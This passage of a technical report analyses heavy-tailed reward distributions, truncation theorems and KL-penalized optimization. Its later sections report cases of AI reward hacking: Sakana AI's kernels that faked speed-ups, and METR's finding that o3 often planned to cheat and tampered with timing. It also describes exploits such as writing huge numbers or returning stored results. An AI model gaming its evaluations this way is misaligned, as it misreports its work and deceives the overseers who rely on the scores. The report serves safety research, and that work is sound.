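The two limit theorems concern the sum of the n observations when α is between 0 and 2. Without a cut-off, such draws have infinite variance, and their sum, suitably centred and rescaled, converges to a stable law, which has a power-law tail with the same exponent. Soft truncation leaves this limit unchanged because the sums with and without the cut-off differ only if at least one draw exceeds M_n, and the probability of that is at most n · P(H > M_n), which goes to zero.

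Under hard truncation, the limit is Gaussian. The fluctuations of the sum are of size

B_n = M_n · √(n · P(H > M_n))

and the sum minus its mean, divided by B_n, converges to a Gaussian with variance 2/(2 − α). The largest observation is about M_n, and B_n/M_n goes to infinity, so no single draw makes a visible difference to the sum. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky also treat the intermediate case, in which n · P(H > M_n) approaches a positive number δ. The limit is then a stable law without its largest jumps, plus a random number of jumps of exactly the cut-off size. That number follows a Poisson distribution with mean δ.

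### One distribution at three sample sizes

A Pareto reward with exponent 1.5 and a cut-off of 10⁴ has a mean of 2.98 and a standard deviation of 19.7. A draw has a 10⁻⁶ chance of reaching the cut-off. The following figures are original calculations.

| Number of draws | Expected draws at the cut-off | Standard deviation of the sum | One cut-off draw, in those standard deviations | Skewness of the sum |
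|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 1,970 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 19,700 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 10⁸ | 100 | 197,000 | 0.051 | 0.026 |

With 10⁴ draws, the cut-off has a 99% chance of leaving the sum unchanged. About 1% of the time, the sum exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations, almost always because of one very large draw. A Gaussian would do so about 3 times in 100,000. With 10⁸ draws, about 100 reach the cut-off and the sum is close to Gaussian. The hard-truncation theorem predicts a standard deviation of 200,000 for the sum, which is within 2% of the exact figure. With 10⁶ draws, there is a 37% chance that no draw reaches the cut-off, and neither the distribution without a cut-off nor a Gaussian describes the sum well.

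The exponent is 1.5 throughout, so it doesn't reflect this change. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) objects to tail exponents and kurtosis partly because neither can be used to compare all classes of distribution. He proposes a score based on how much data a researcher needs to make meaningful statements, ranging from 0 for a Gaussian to 1 for the fattest possible tail. The score is defined for sums of a given number of draws, so it can differ between the first and last rows of the table.

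### Sums far from their mean

Rewards with exponents above 2 have finite variance even without a cut-off, so their sums become Gaussian near the centre with or without one. The comparison for these rewards should instead use the probability that a sum lies very far from its mean, which heavy tails still affect. Chakrabarty (2011) studied this probability for every positive exponent in *Effect of Truncation on Large Deviations for Heavy-Tailed Random Vectors*.

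Without a cut-off, very large sums follow the principle of a single big jump. Under soft truncation, one draw can contribute at most about M_n. To exceed the mean by r cut-offs, where r lies between k − 1 and k, the sum therefore needs k very large draws, and the probability is approximately

C_r · [n · P(H > M_n)]^k

with a constant C_r that depends on r and α. For exponents above 2, the theorem also requires the cut-off to be much larger than √(n · ln M_n), so that ordinary fluctuations cannot produce sums of this size.

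In the example with 10⁴ draws, this formula gives about a 3% chance of exceeding the mean by half the cut-off, and about a 0.03% chance of exceeding it by 1.5 times the cut-off. A Gaussian with the same standard deviation would give 0.6% and about 10⁻¹⁴. The cut-off makes a second jump necessary for the larger excess, but the probabilities remain far from Gaussian. Under hard truncation, Chakrabarty finds that the probabilities follow the same kind of law as those for sums of light-tailed draws. He could not solve the intermediate regime.

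### Estimating the exponent without knowing the cut-off

The usual way to estimate a power-law exponent is the Hill estimator. Sort the sample from largest to smallest, X₍₁₎ ≥ X₍₂₎ ≥ …, choose a number k, and compute

h = (1/k) · Σ ln(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₎), with i running from 1 to k

For a power law, h approaches 1/α, so 1/h estimates the exponent. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky prove that this estimate still works when the tail is cut off, if k is much smaller than n but much larger than n · P(H > M_n) + 1. With a smaller k, the estimate can fail because many of the top observations are equal, so their logarithms are too close together.

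For the truncated Pareto law, the estimated exponent is about α / (1 − m/k), where m is the expected number of draws at the cut-off and k is the number of top observations used. With 10⁸ draws from the example, m is 100. Using the top 200 observations gives an exponent of about 3, twice the true value, while using the top 10,000 gives 1.52. A researcher who used only the most extreme observations would therefore conclude that the tail was much lighter than the power law below the cut-off.

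Since the cut-off is unknown in practice, Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky choose k from the data. They take the share of observations above a fraction γ of the sample maximum, raise it to a power β_H between 0 and 1, and multiply by n. (They call the power β; the subscript here distinguishes it from the KL coefficient.) In the example, setting γ and β_H to 0.5 gives a k of about 168,000, which almost eliminates the bias.

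They also propose tests of whether truncation is soft or hard. One uses the ratio

Z = Σ |X_j|^A / max |X_j|^A

where A is larger than α. Under soft truncation, a few observations supply most of the sum and Z stays moderate. Under hard truncation, many observations are near the maximum and Z goes to infinity. With A = 3 in the example, Z averages about 2 in the soft limit and is about 200 for 10⁸ draws. The test rejects soft truncation at the 5% level when Z exceeds 4.3.

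The results were less clear on real data. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky applied their tests to an hour of internet traffic recorded at a large company in 2006. For 21 million delays between exchanges, split into four periods, the tests rejected soft truncation in two periods at the 1% level and in a third at the 2.5% level, but not in the fourth. They did not reject hard truncation in any period. The tests rejected neither hypothesis for the sizes of 22 million transferred objects, and Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky call for more powerful tests. Even a very large sample may therefore not show whether a cut-off has begun to matter.

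### What a sample reaches and what the optimum weighs

If s(M) is the surprisal of reaching the cut-off, the expected number of draws that reach it in a sample of n is e^(ln n − s(M)). Truncation is effectively soft when ln n, the sampling reach, is well below s(M), and hard when it is well above. In the example, s(M) is 13.8 nats, so truncation is effectively soft for 10⁴ draws, where the sampling reach is 9.2 nats, and hard for 10⁸ draws, where it is 18.4 nats.

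The optimal policy under a KL penalty does not depend on n at all. It depends on the KL coefficient β and on reward per nat, which at the top of this distribution is about 720. The two comparisons can give opposite answers:

| Number of draws | β | Sum of the sampled rewards | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁴ | heavy-tailed | close to the base policy |
| 10⁸ | 100 | nearly Gaussian | almost always at or near the top reward |

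In the first row, exp(U/β) is at most e, so no text's probability grows by more than a factor of about 2.7. In the second row, exponential tilting multiplies the probability of the top reward by e¹⁰⁰, which is more than enough to offset a base probability of one in a million. So well-behaved averages in a large sample are not evidence that the KL penalty will keep the policy near the base.

Training lies between these two cases. Sampling reach would limit a run that drew all its texts from the base policy, but reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, which changes during training. If training has made a text e²⁰ times as probable as it was under the base policy, a million fresh samples can include it even if its base surprisal is about 34 nats, 20 more than the original reach. The algorithm can raise the probability of a text it has never sampled only because the network generalizes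 from the texts it has sampled. How far this can extend the reach depends on whether the texts sampled along the way also earn higher scores.

### Letting the length limit grow

The formal definition of a heavy tail uses a limit that finite text does not have. We can restore a limit by considering a sequence of models with maximum text length T = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each model's largest reward is finite but may grow with T. By the criterion given earlier, the sequence acts heavy-tailed if the reward per nat of its highest-scoring texts goes to infinity as T grows.

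A text's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so it usually grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, T. If reaching the top reward requires particular tokens throughout the text, the top reward must grow faster than T for the sequence to act heavy-tailed.

Suppose, as an original example, that the base policy chooses each token independently and picks a certain token with probability 1%. The reward depends on k, the number of times this token appears. The best text of length T repeats this token T times and has a surprisal of 4.6 · T nats.

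| Reward | Reward per nat of the best text, T = 133 | Reward per nat of the best text, T = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| √k | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| k | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| k² | 29 | 222 |

If the reward is k, reward and surprisal grow in the same proportion as texts get longer. The same is true of any reward that adds up a bounded score for each token, because it can grow no faster than T. If the reward is k², longer texts can change the optimal policy even when the penalty stays at β = 100. The policy stays close to the base when T is 133, but when T is 1,024 it almost always writes the repeated token from beginning to end.

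The condition on T has an exception when a high reward depends on only a few tokens. Suppose it requires ten particular tokens at the start, each with probability 1%, and the rest of the text can be anything. Reaching that reward then takes 46 nats at every length, so even a top reward that grew as slowly as √T would eventually exceed β per nat for any fixed β. A short phrase that exploits a flaw in the reward model is therefore more dangerous than an exploit that requires control of the whole text.

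Longer texts also make the maximum harder to find by ordinary sampling. In the repeated-token example with T = 133, the best text has a surprisal of 612 nats, so a researcher would need about 10²⁶⁶ samples to expect to see it once. Unless the number of samples grows exponentially with T, truncation is soft for any reward whose maximum requires control of the whole text.

### A selector among n heavy-tailed rewards

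Zhang and colleagues give an example in which every set of options is finite and heavy-tailed behaviour emerges as the set grows. Each of the n options has an independent reward with the Weibull tail P(X ≥ x) = exp(−x^θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. With probability ε, a selector picks the option with the largest reward. Otherwise, it picks an option uniformly at random.

They measure how much the choice depends on the rewards by mutual information. In this example, it equals the KL divergence between the selector's choice, given the n rewards, and a uniformly random choice. The uniform choice therefore plays the part of the base policy. The exact value is

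I = ((n − 1)/n) · (1 − ε) · ln(1 − ε) + (((n − 1)ε + 1)/n) · ln((n − 1)ε + 1)

If ε = c/ln n for a constant c, the mutual information stays bounded as n grows. The largest of the n rewards has a mean of order (ln n)^(1/θ), so the average selected reward grows at least as fast as (ln n)^(1/θ − 1). The average selected reward therefore goes to infinity when θ is below 1.

The divergence is slow. With θ = 1/2 and c = 1, the average reward before selection is 2, and exact calculation gives these values:

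| Number of rewards n | Probability ε of picking the largest | Mutual information (nats) | Average selected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.145 | 0.59 | 10 |
| 10⁶ | 0.072 | 0.74 | 17 |
| 10¹² | 0.036 | 0.84 | 31 |

At n = 10⁶, the selector gains 15 units of reward with I at three-quarters of a nat. Multiplying the number of options by a million less than doubles the average reward. For exponential rewards with mean 1 (θ = 1), the average selected reward is about 2 in all three rows. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 1, the average is at most √(2I), or 1.2 at n = 10⁶, according to a bound that Zhang and colleagues credit to Russo and Zou.

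There are far more than 10¹² possible texts. For the 10⁵⁹⁹ texts of 133 tokens counted earlier, ln n is about 1,380. If each text had an independent Weibull reward with θ = 1/2 and all texts were equally likely under the base policy, the same selector would average about 1,380 units of reward at a divergence of one nat. The largest reward grows roughly as T², faster than T, as the condition on length requires. But this selector has access to the rewards of all these texts. For a procedure that could score only a million of them, the second row of the table would apply instead.

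Treating the rewards of different texts as independent is a strong simplification. Real reward models give similar scores to similar texts, so there are fewer independent chances to find an extreme reward, but gradual search may find the extremes more easily.

### Exponents that change with the range

So far the exponent has been the same at every level below the cut-off. Many distributions have no single exponent, and for these a fit depends on which part of the tail the researcher uses. The local exponent at x is the slope

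α(x) = −d ln F̄(x) / d ln x

which equals α everywhere for a Pareto law. Consider a lognormal reward whose logarithm is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 3. Its local exponent at z standard deviations on the logarithmic scale is φ(z) / (σ · (1 − Φ(z))), where φ and Φ are the standard Gaussian density and distribution function.

| Standard deviations z | Reward | Surprisal (nats) | Local exponent | Expected number above this level in 10⁶ samples |
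|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 1,350 |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 15.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 53 | 3.4 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its exponent rises without limit farther into the tail, so it eventually becomes lighter than every power law. Given enough data, the Hill estimator would give an exponent of about 1.2 for values above three standard deviations and 1.8 for those above five. A million samples include plenty of values above three standard deviations but usually none above five.

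Extrapolating from the first estimate can produce large errors. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) describes Weissman's standard formula for extending a Hill fit to rarer events. Applied to the lognormal from three standard deviations, the formula estimates that the reward exceeded with a one-in-a-trillion chance is about 5 × 10¹¹. The true value is about 1.5 × 10⁹, roughly 300 times lower.

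Extreme value theory has a name for this problem and a partial remedy. The usual approach fits the amount by which observations exceed a threshold u with a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ_u)^(−1/ξ)

where σ_u is a scale. A positive shape ξ gives a power law with exponent 1/ξ, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail with a maximum. The theory predicts the value of ξ in the limit of very high thresholds. A penultimate approximation instead uses the value suited to the threshold at hand. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, give the recipe: compute r(u) = F̄(u)/f(u), where f is the density, and take its derivative, r′(u), as the shape. They explain that maximum-likelihood estimates tend to be closer to this value than to the limit, and that extrapolation far beyond the data is inevitably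 biased.

For the lognormal above, the recipe gives a shape of 0.83 at three standard deviations and 0.54 at five, corresponding to exponents of 1.2 and 1.8. The limiting shape is zero, as it is for the Gaussian and exponential distributions, so it does not distinguish the heavy-tailed lognormal from these light-tailed distributions.

The opposite error can occur with a Gaussian, which has no maximum but can look as if it does. Belzile and Davison note in their 2026 review that its shape parameter approaches zero so slowly that it is negative for all practical purposes. At a threshold of three standard deviations, the recipe gives a shape of −0.086, which implies a maximum at about 6.5 standard deviations. A fitted cut-off is therefore weak evidence of a real one, just as a fitted power law is weak evidence that the power law continues.

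Approximations to the maximum of n Gaussian draws improve only slowly as n grows. According to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019), the error shrinks in proportion to 1/ln n with the limiting shape and 1/(ln n)² with the penultimate shape. For a million draws, 1/ln n is about 0.07 and 1/(ln n)² is about 0.005.

The Hill estimator also gives a different result when a constant is added to every observation. This is a weakness for reward models, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Exponential tilting multiplies every text's weight by the same factor, and rescaling removes it. If rewards follow a Pareto law with exponent 3, the estimate from the top thousandth of a large sample is 3, but it rises to 5.2 after adding 10 to every reward. A generalized Pareto fit avoids this problem because it uses only the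 distances above the threshold. It still requires a choice of threshold, for which Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures.

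## Rewards read from a number, a bank balance or a timer

For some rewards, we can tell how far the tail could extend from how the score is produced, without estimating it from data. A judge who rates answers on an open-ended scale might be manipulated into writing an extremely high number. An agent paid according to its wealth might falsify its bank balance. Agents trained in simulated worlds have exploited errors in physics simulators to reach values thousands of times larger than normal. In each case the reward is a quantity that an output states or causes, and even a short output can make it very large.

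One enormous reward proves only that an outlier exists. A heavy tail also requires intermediate rewards, with probabilities that fall slowly as the reward rises.

### A reward equal to the number written

Suppose the reward is the number that the model writes. The base policy writes a 1 and then adds zeros. At each step it adds another zero with probability 0.01 and otherwise stops, and it must stop after 100 zeros. The chance of writing at least d zeros, and so of earning at least 10^d, is

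P(U ≥ 10^d) = 10^(−2d)

The reward distribution matches a Pareto tail with exponent 2 at the powers of ten. The policy can write only 101 different texts, but their rewards run from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. The model and the figures derived from it are original to this report.

| Zeros | Reward | Chance of at least this many | Surprisal (nats) | Reward per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10⁻² | 4.6 | 1.9 |
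| 3 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 72 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 46 | 2.2 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 461 | 2.2 × 10⁹⁷ |

Each extra zero adds 4.6 nats of surprisal but multiplies the reward by ten, so reward per nat grows almost tenfold with every zero.

The average reward under the base policy is 1.1. To raise it by 10, a policy needs to write the longest number with probability α = 10⁻⁹⁹. Kwa and colleagues approximate the KL divergence from moving probability α to one text of base probability q as α · ln(α/q). With q = 10⁻²⁰⁰, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁷ nats.

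Nobody would ever see the answer responsible for the increase. Drawing a billion answers every second for the age of the universe would produce about 4 × 10²⁶ answers, but the base policy writes the longest number once in 10²⁰⁰ answers and the new policy once in 10⁹⁹. The new policy's expected reward is 11.1, but any sample a developer could draw would average about 1.1, as before.

The standard deviation is just as hard to measure. Each extra zero the length limit allows adds about 1 to the variance, so the true standard deviation is 9.9. A sample of a million numbers contains on average one with three or more zeros, and the standard deviation of the sample is usually below 2.

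Exponent notation makes the problem worse. If the scoring program accepts "1e308" as a number, a five-character answer can earn a reward of 10³⁰⁸. A base policy that writes this text once in 100 million answers has an average reward of about 10³⁰⁰ before any optimization. A sample of a million answers would still have a 99% chance of not including it.

### Isolated extremes and slopes

We can change the rewards so that every text earns 1 except the number with 100 zeros, which still earns 10¹⁰⁰. Raising the average by 10 requires the same KL divergence as before, 2 × 10⁻⁹⁷ nats, and the optimal policy at any ordinary β still writes that number almost every time. Training, however, would go very differently in the two cases.

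With the original rewards, each extra zero multiplies the reward by ten. Suppose each round of training draws 1,000 texts from the current policy and then makes the longest number among them almost certain. In the first round, about ten texts contain at least one zero. Once training has made the first zero almost certain, about ten of the next 1,000 texts contain a second one, and so on. Training reaches 100 zeros after about 90 rounds and 90,000 texts. This calculation assumes that the network learns every position separately. It would need fewer rounds if it generalized from one zero to the next.

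With the changed rewards, the same 90,000 texts all earn 1, so training has no differences in reward to reinforce. The extreme text is isolated, and a search could find it only by using some clue other than the reward.

The KL penalty can block a slope too, but it does so near the bottom. A number begins to take over the tilted policy when its reward per nat exceeds β:

| β | Fewest zeros with reward per nat above β | Chance under the base policy |
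|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻² |
| 10 | 2 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 4 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

At β = 10, a first batch of 100,000 texts contains about ten numbers with two or more zeros, which is enough for training to start moving toward larger numbers. At β = 1,000, the batch probably contains nothing above two zeros, and exponential tilting makes the two-zero number only about a tenth more likely, so training would stay near the base policy. The exact optimum is the 100-zero number at both values of β, but a large β protects this model because sampling doesn't reach numbers large enough for the reward to outweigh the penalty.

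Some training algorithms also remove most of the effect of a reward's size. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used one called Group Relative Policy Optimization to train a language model to write faster programs for graphics processors. The algorithm samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, no answer's normalized reward can exceed √15, or about 3.9, however large its raw reward was.

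This normalization does not remove the incentive to write longer numbers, because the longest number still gets the highest score in its group. It also shrinks the differences between ordinary answers when one reward is extreme. If a group of 16 contains a reward of a million, two answers with rewards of 1 and 2 end up only 0.000004 apart after normalization. The update then reinforces the extreme answer and carries almost no information about which ordinary answer was better.

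### Ceilings from number formats and from the world

Computers store rewards in formats with a largest finite value. In 16-bit floating point, five bits encode the power of two and ten encode the fraction, so the largest value is

(2 − 2⁻¹⁰) · 2¹⁵ = 65,504

The usual rounding rule turns any value of 65,520 or more into infinity. Subtracting an infinite group average from an infinite reward then gives an undefined result, which can ruin the whole update. A program might prevent this by replacing every overflow with the largest finite value. The next table uses this replacement and allows the number-writing model to add as many zeros as the format can use.

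| Format | Largest reward | Zeros needed | Reward per nat at the top | KL divergence for a gain of 10 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 65,504 | 5 | 2,800 | 0.002 |
| 32-bit floating point | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 39 | 1.9 × 10³⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 64-bit floating point | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 309 | 1.3 × 10³⁰⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻³⁰⁵ |

Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has nearly the same range as the 32-bit format but less precision. Choosing between the two 16-bit formats can therefore change the cut-off by a factor of more than 10³³.

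Of the ceilings in the table, only the ordinary 16-bit one makes much difference. It ends the slope at five zeros, because further zeros add to the KL divergence without raising the reward. But the top reward still gives 2,800 units per nat, so the penalty would keep the tilted policy near the base only if β were above roughly 2,800. A format limit prevents infinite rewards but doesn't make the reward safe, and a developer who wants a lower ceiling has to clip the reward deliberately.

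When a text causes the reward instead of stating it, the limit on the reward may come from outside the computer. A trading agent that earns money honestly eventually runs out of capital or people to trade with, but one that falsifies its balance is limited only by the largest number the balance field can hold. A signed 64-bit integer that counts cents can hold about 92 quadrillion dollars.

Honest profits can be heavy-tailed as well. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose owner cares about rare, enormous gains and losses. Part of the heavy tail then comes from the true utility V, so their corollary on catastrophic Goodhart, which requires a light-tailed V, does not apply. U is the same for a large balance whether the agent earned it or fabricated it.

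### Why a timer can give a heavy tail

Developers often reward a program by its speed-up, which is the running time of a reference program divided by the measured time of the new one:

U = t_ref / t

The reward goes to infinity as t goes to zero. If the measured time has a positive probability density f(0) near zero, then for large x

P(U > x) = P(t < t_ref / x) ≈ f(0) · t_ref / x

This is a power law with exponent 1, so its mean is infinite unless the tail is cut off. The derivation is original. It requires measured times that can come arbitrarily close to zero, but no unusual assumption about the programs.

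Real running times cannot get arbitrarily close to zero, because a processor needs some minimum time to move the data and do the arithmetic. Suppose the reward is the reference's running time divided by the program's. If the reference takes 1 millisecond and the hardware needs at least a quarter of that, the reward cannot exceed 4 when the time is measured correctly. A flaw in the measurement removes this limit, and the resolution of the clock then sets the maximum. If the clock cannot register less than a microsecond, the largest reward is 1,000.

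Developers can use the hardware limit to recognize false scores without first finding the flaw. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* includes a guideline for checking whether claimed speed-ups make sense. KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks in which a language model tries to write a faster version of a neural-network computation. The programs the model writes are called kernels, and most use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors.

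### Sakana AI's false speed-ups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write and improve kernels. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, the standard software library for such work. Within days, after a Twitter user had examined the kernels, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some were bogus. The system had found a way to pass the evaluation without doing the work being evaluated.

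In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana AI apologized, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise its results. For the company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13×. The average was 1.49× after they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that passed the benchmark's checks had false speed-ups of 50× to 120×.

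These two averages are not enough to tell a heavy tail from a few outliers. Three false scores of about 110 among the 200 tasks would account for the whole difference, and so would forty of about 10. The second possibility is plausible because Lange and colleagues cite an outside review that found problems in about 40 of the benchmark's tasks.

Other researchers now check the highest scores for signs of gaming. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) compares its own system with Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000 kernels on 59 problems. For each problem, the paper takes the fastest kernel that the archive lists as correct and checks it for gaming. If that kernel fails, the paper checks the next fastest, and continues until one passes or none remain. This removes false scores, however high, if the check recognizes them.

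### The spread of speed-ups in CUDA-L1

Li and colleagues published enough of the distribution of speed-ups to say more about its tail. In the first version of their paper, their trained model's speed-up averaged 17.7 across all 250 KernelBench tasks, but the median was only 1.81. The speed-up exceeded 7.08 on a quarter of the tasks, and the largest was 449.

One outlier cannot explain this average, which would still be 16.0 without the task that scored 449. Since three-quarters of the tasks scored at most 7.08, the top quarter must average at least 60. From 7.08 to 449, the reward grows by a factor of 63, and the share of tasks scoring at least that much falls by about the same factor, from one in four to one in 250. This gives an exponent of 1, the same as for the reciprocal of a time.

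The match may be a coincidence, because an exponent estimated from a single maximum is noisy. On a different processor, where the largest speed-up was 1,001, the same calculation gives 0.75. The exponent also varies along the distribution and is only about 0.5 between the median and the 75th percentile. Still, these scores are effectively heavy-tailed over roughly two orders of magnitude.

These scores come from different tasks, though, while the theorem concerns different answers to one prompt. If a task's reference program is very slow, any competent answer can achieve a large speed-up, whatever the tail of the rewards within that task. Some of the scores may also be false, because Lange and colleagues found exploitable flaws in these tasks.

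The stages of training show how little the original model's answers revealed about the eventual scores. A failed program scores zero.

| Version of the model | Median speed-up | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 before training, best of 5 attempts | 0 | 0.38 | 5.29 |
| After imitating successful programs from six models | 1.00 | 1.20 | 62.9 |
| After further training on its own correct programs | 1.10 | 4.12 | 315 |
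| After reinforcement learning on measured speed | 1.81 | 17.7 | 449 |

The original model never exceeded 5.29 in 1,250 attempts, while the final one reached 85 times that. This resembles the slope in the number-writing model, where each round brings higher scores within reach of the next. But the first two of the three training stages selected programs only for running and giving correct answers, and most of the rise in the maximum came before speed was rewarded.

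To measure speed accurately, Li and colleagues timed each program for 30 minutes and used a median to limit the effect of outliers. When a speed-up exceeded 3 or was more than double the previous record, they repeated the test on a second processor and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. These precautions remove random errors, but a program that exploits a flaw in the measurement will usually get the same false score on both processors. The model did learn to cheat early in training, by shrinking the task or returning stored results, so the researchers added instructions to the prompt that prohibited both.

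### Cheating that is no longer rare

Instructions may be a weak remedy. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, describes giving OpenAI's o3 model programming and research tasks. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs. When the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had likely intended, the figure was 95%, according to the table reprinted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). With so few runs, the increase could be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped.

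In one of METR's examples, o3 was asked to write a fast kernel. It submitted a program that obtained the correct answer without computing it and interfered with the timing, so that the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast. This is an isolated jump in reward, from an ordinary score almost to the limit of the clock, with no sequence of slightly faster programs in between. METR excluded the successful cheating that it could find from its reported results.

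METR tested two ways to detect cheating in another model's runs. One was to search for unusually high scores, and the other was to have a second language model read the runs. Together they found five real cases, and the score search found three of the five. The score search could not work on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks, because no score there can exceed 1. A cap on the reward limits the size of the error, but it also hides the error from this kind of search.

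The frequency of cheating matters more for a KL penalty than the size of the scores, because the penalty depends on how unlikely the behavior is under the base policy. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, which corresponds to a surprisal of about 5 nats. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. If a developer used o3 as the base policy for further training on that task, the penalty for cheating would be almost zero, and even a modest reward would be enough to sustain it, without a heavy tail in the reward error.

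Repeated training can lower surprisal in this way even when the error is small. According to MIRI, an OpenAI reward model gave somewhat higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention the creatures, and OpenAI then trained new models on some of those models' answers. Each generation started from a policy that already mentioned creatures more often, until several models mentioned them excessively.

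## Every one-token answer scored by ten reward models

For very short answers, researchers can measure the whole reward distribution, because a model limited to a single token has only as many possible answers as its vocabulary has entries. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored all of them as replies to one prompt:

"What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

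The ten reward models are all open. Nine came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the highest-placed model with 2 billion parameters. The largest has 27 billion. Four are based on Google's Gemma 2, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and six on Meta's Llama 3 family, whose vocabulary has about 128,000. Besides English words, the vocabularies contain word fragments, other languages, computer code, emoji and control tokens, so most of the one-token answers are nonsense.

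### The highest scores

Christian and colleagues print individual scores for two of the ten models, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which share a developer.

| Rank of token | GRM-Gemma2-2B | GRM-Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.594 ("LOVE") | 3.359 ("freedom") |
| 2 | 4.562 | 3.266 |
| 3 | 4.469 | 3.266 |
| 5 | 4.312 | 3.203 |
| 10 | 4.188 | 2.672 |
| 22 | 3.859 | 2.156 |
| Last | −9.625 | −11.438 |

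Neither list has a token that scores far from all the others. In the Gemma model, the top token leads the second by 0.03, and both are spellings of "love" that differ only in a leading space. The printed scores fit the bfloat16 number format, which has steps of 1/32 between 4 and 8, so this lead is probably the smallest the format can show. The first 22 tokens contain only nine different words, because capitals and spaces produce several versions of each. The gap between the top two words is also small, with "felicity" 0.125 below "love".

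Relative to the mean and standard deviation of the roughly 85,500 tokens that both vocabularies contain, the top token is about 7.1 standard deviations above the mean in the Gemma model and 6.3 in the Llama model, while the lowest is only about 3 below. The largest of that many Gaussian draws would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of as many exponential draws about 10.9. By this original comparison, the upper tail of both models is heavier than a Gaussian's but doesn't reach as far as an exponential's.

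### The shape of ten distributions

The paper gives summary figures for the other models, again over the shared tokens. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the published variances. Skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean measured in standard deviations, is 0 for a Gaussian and 2 for an exponential distribution.

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Skewness |
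|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −18.7 | 2.4 | 1.12 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.1 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | −14.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | −6.8 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.03 | below 0.04 | 1.06 |
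| GRM-Gemma2-2B | −5.3 | 1.4 | 1.46 |

All ten distributions are skewed to the right, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring much higher. Christian and colleagues think this may suit RLHF, which raises expected reward and therefore depends most on distinctions among high scores. The optimal policy depends on the standard deviation of the scores but not on their mean. The standard deviations for ArmoRM and the first Skywork Gemma model differ by a factor of about 100, so the same β would impose a severe penalty with one and a negligible penalty with the other.

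Skewness is weak evidence about tails, though. A lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5 is heavy-tailed, yet its skewness is 1.75, about the same as URM's. A moderate skewness also doesn't rule out an isolated extreme, because one token out of 85,500 that scored 50 standard deviations above the mean would add only about 1.5 to the skewness. Published results therefore show whether the top token is isolated for only two of the ten models. Anyone could check the other eight using the complete scores, which Christian and colleagues have released with their code.

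### What scores highest, and whether it deserves to

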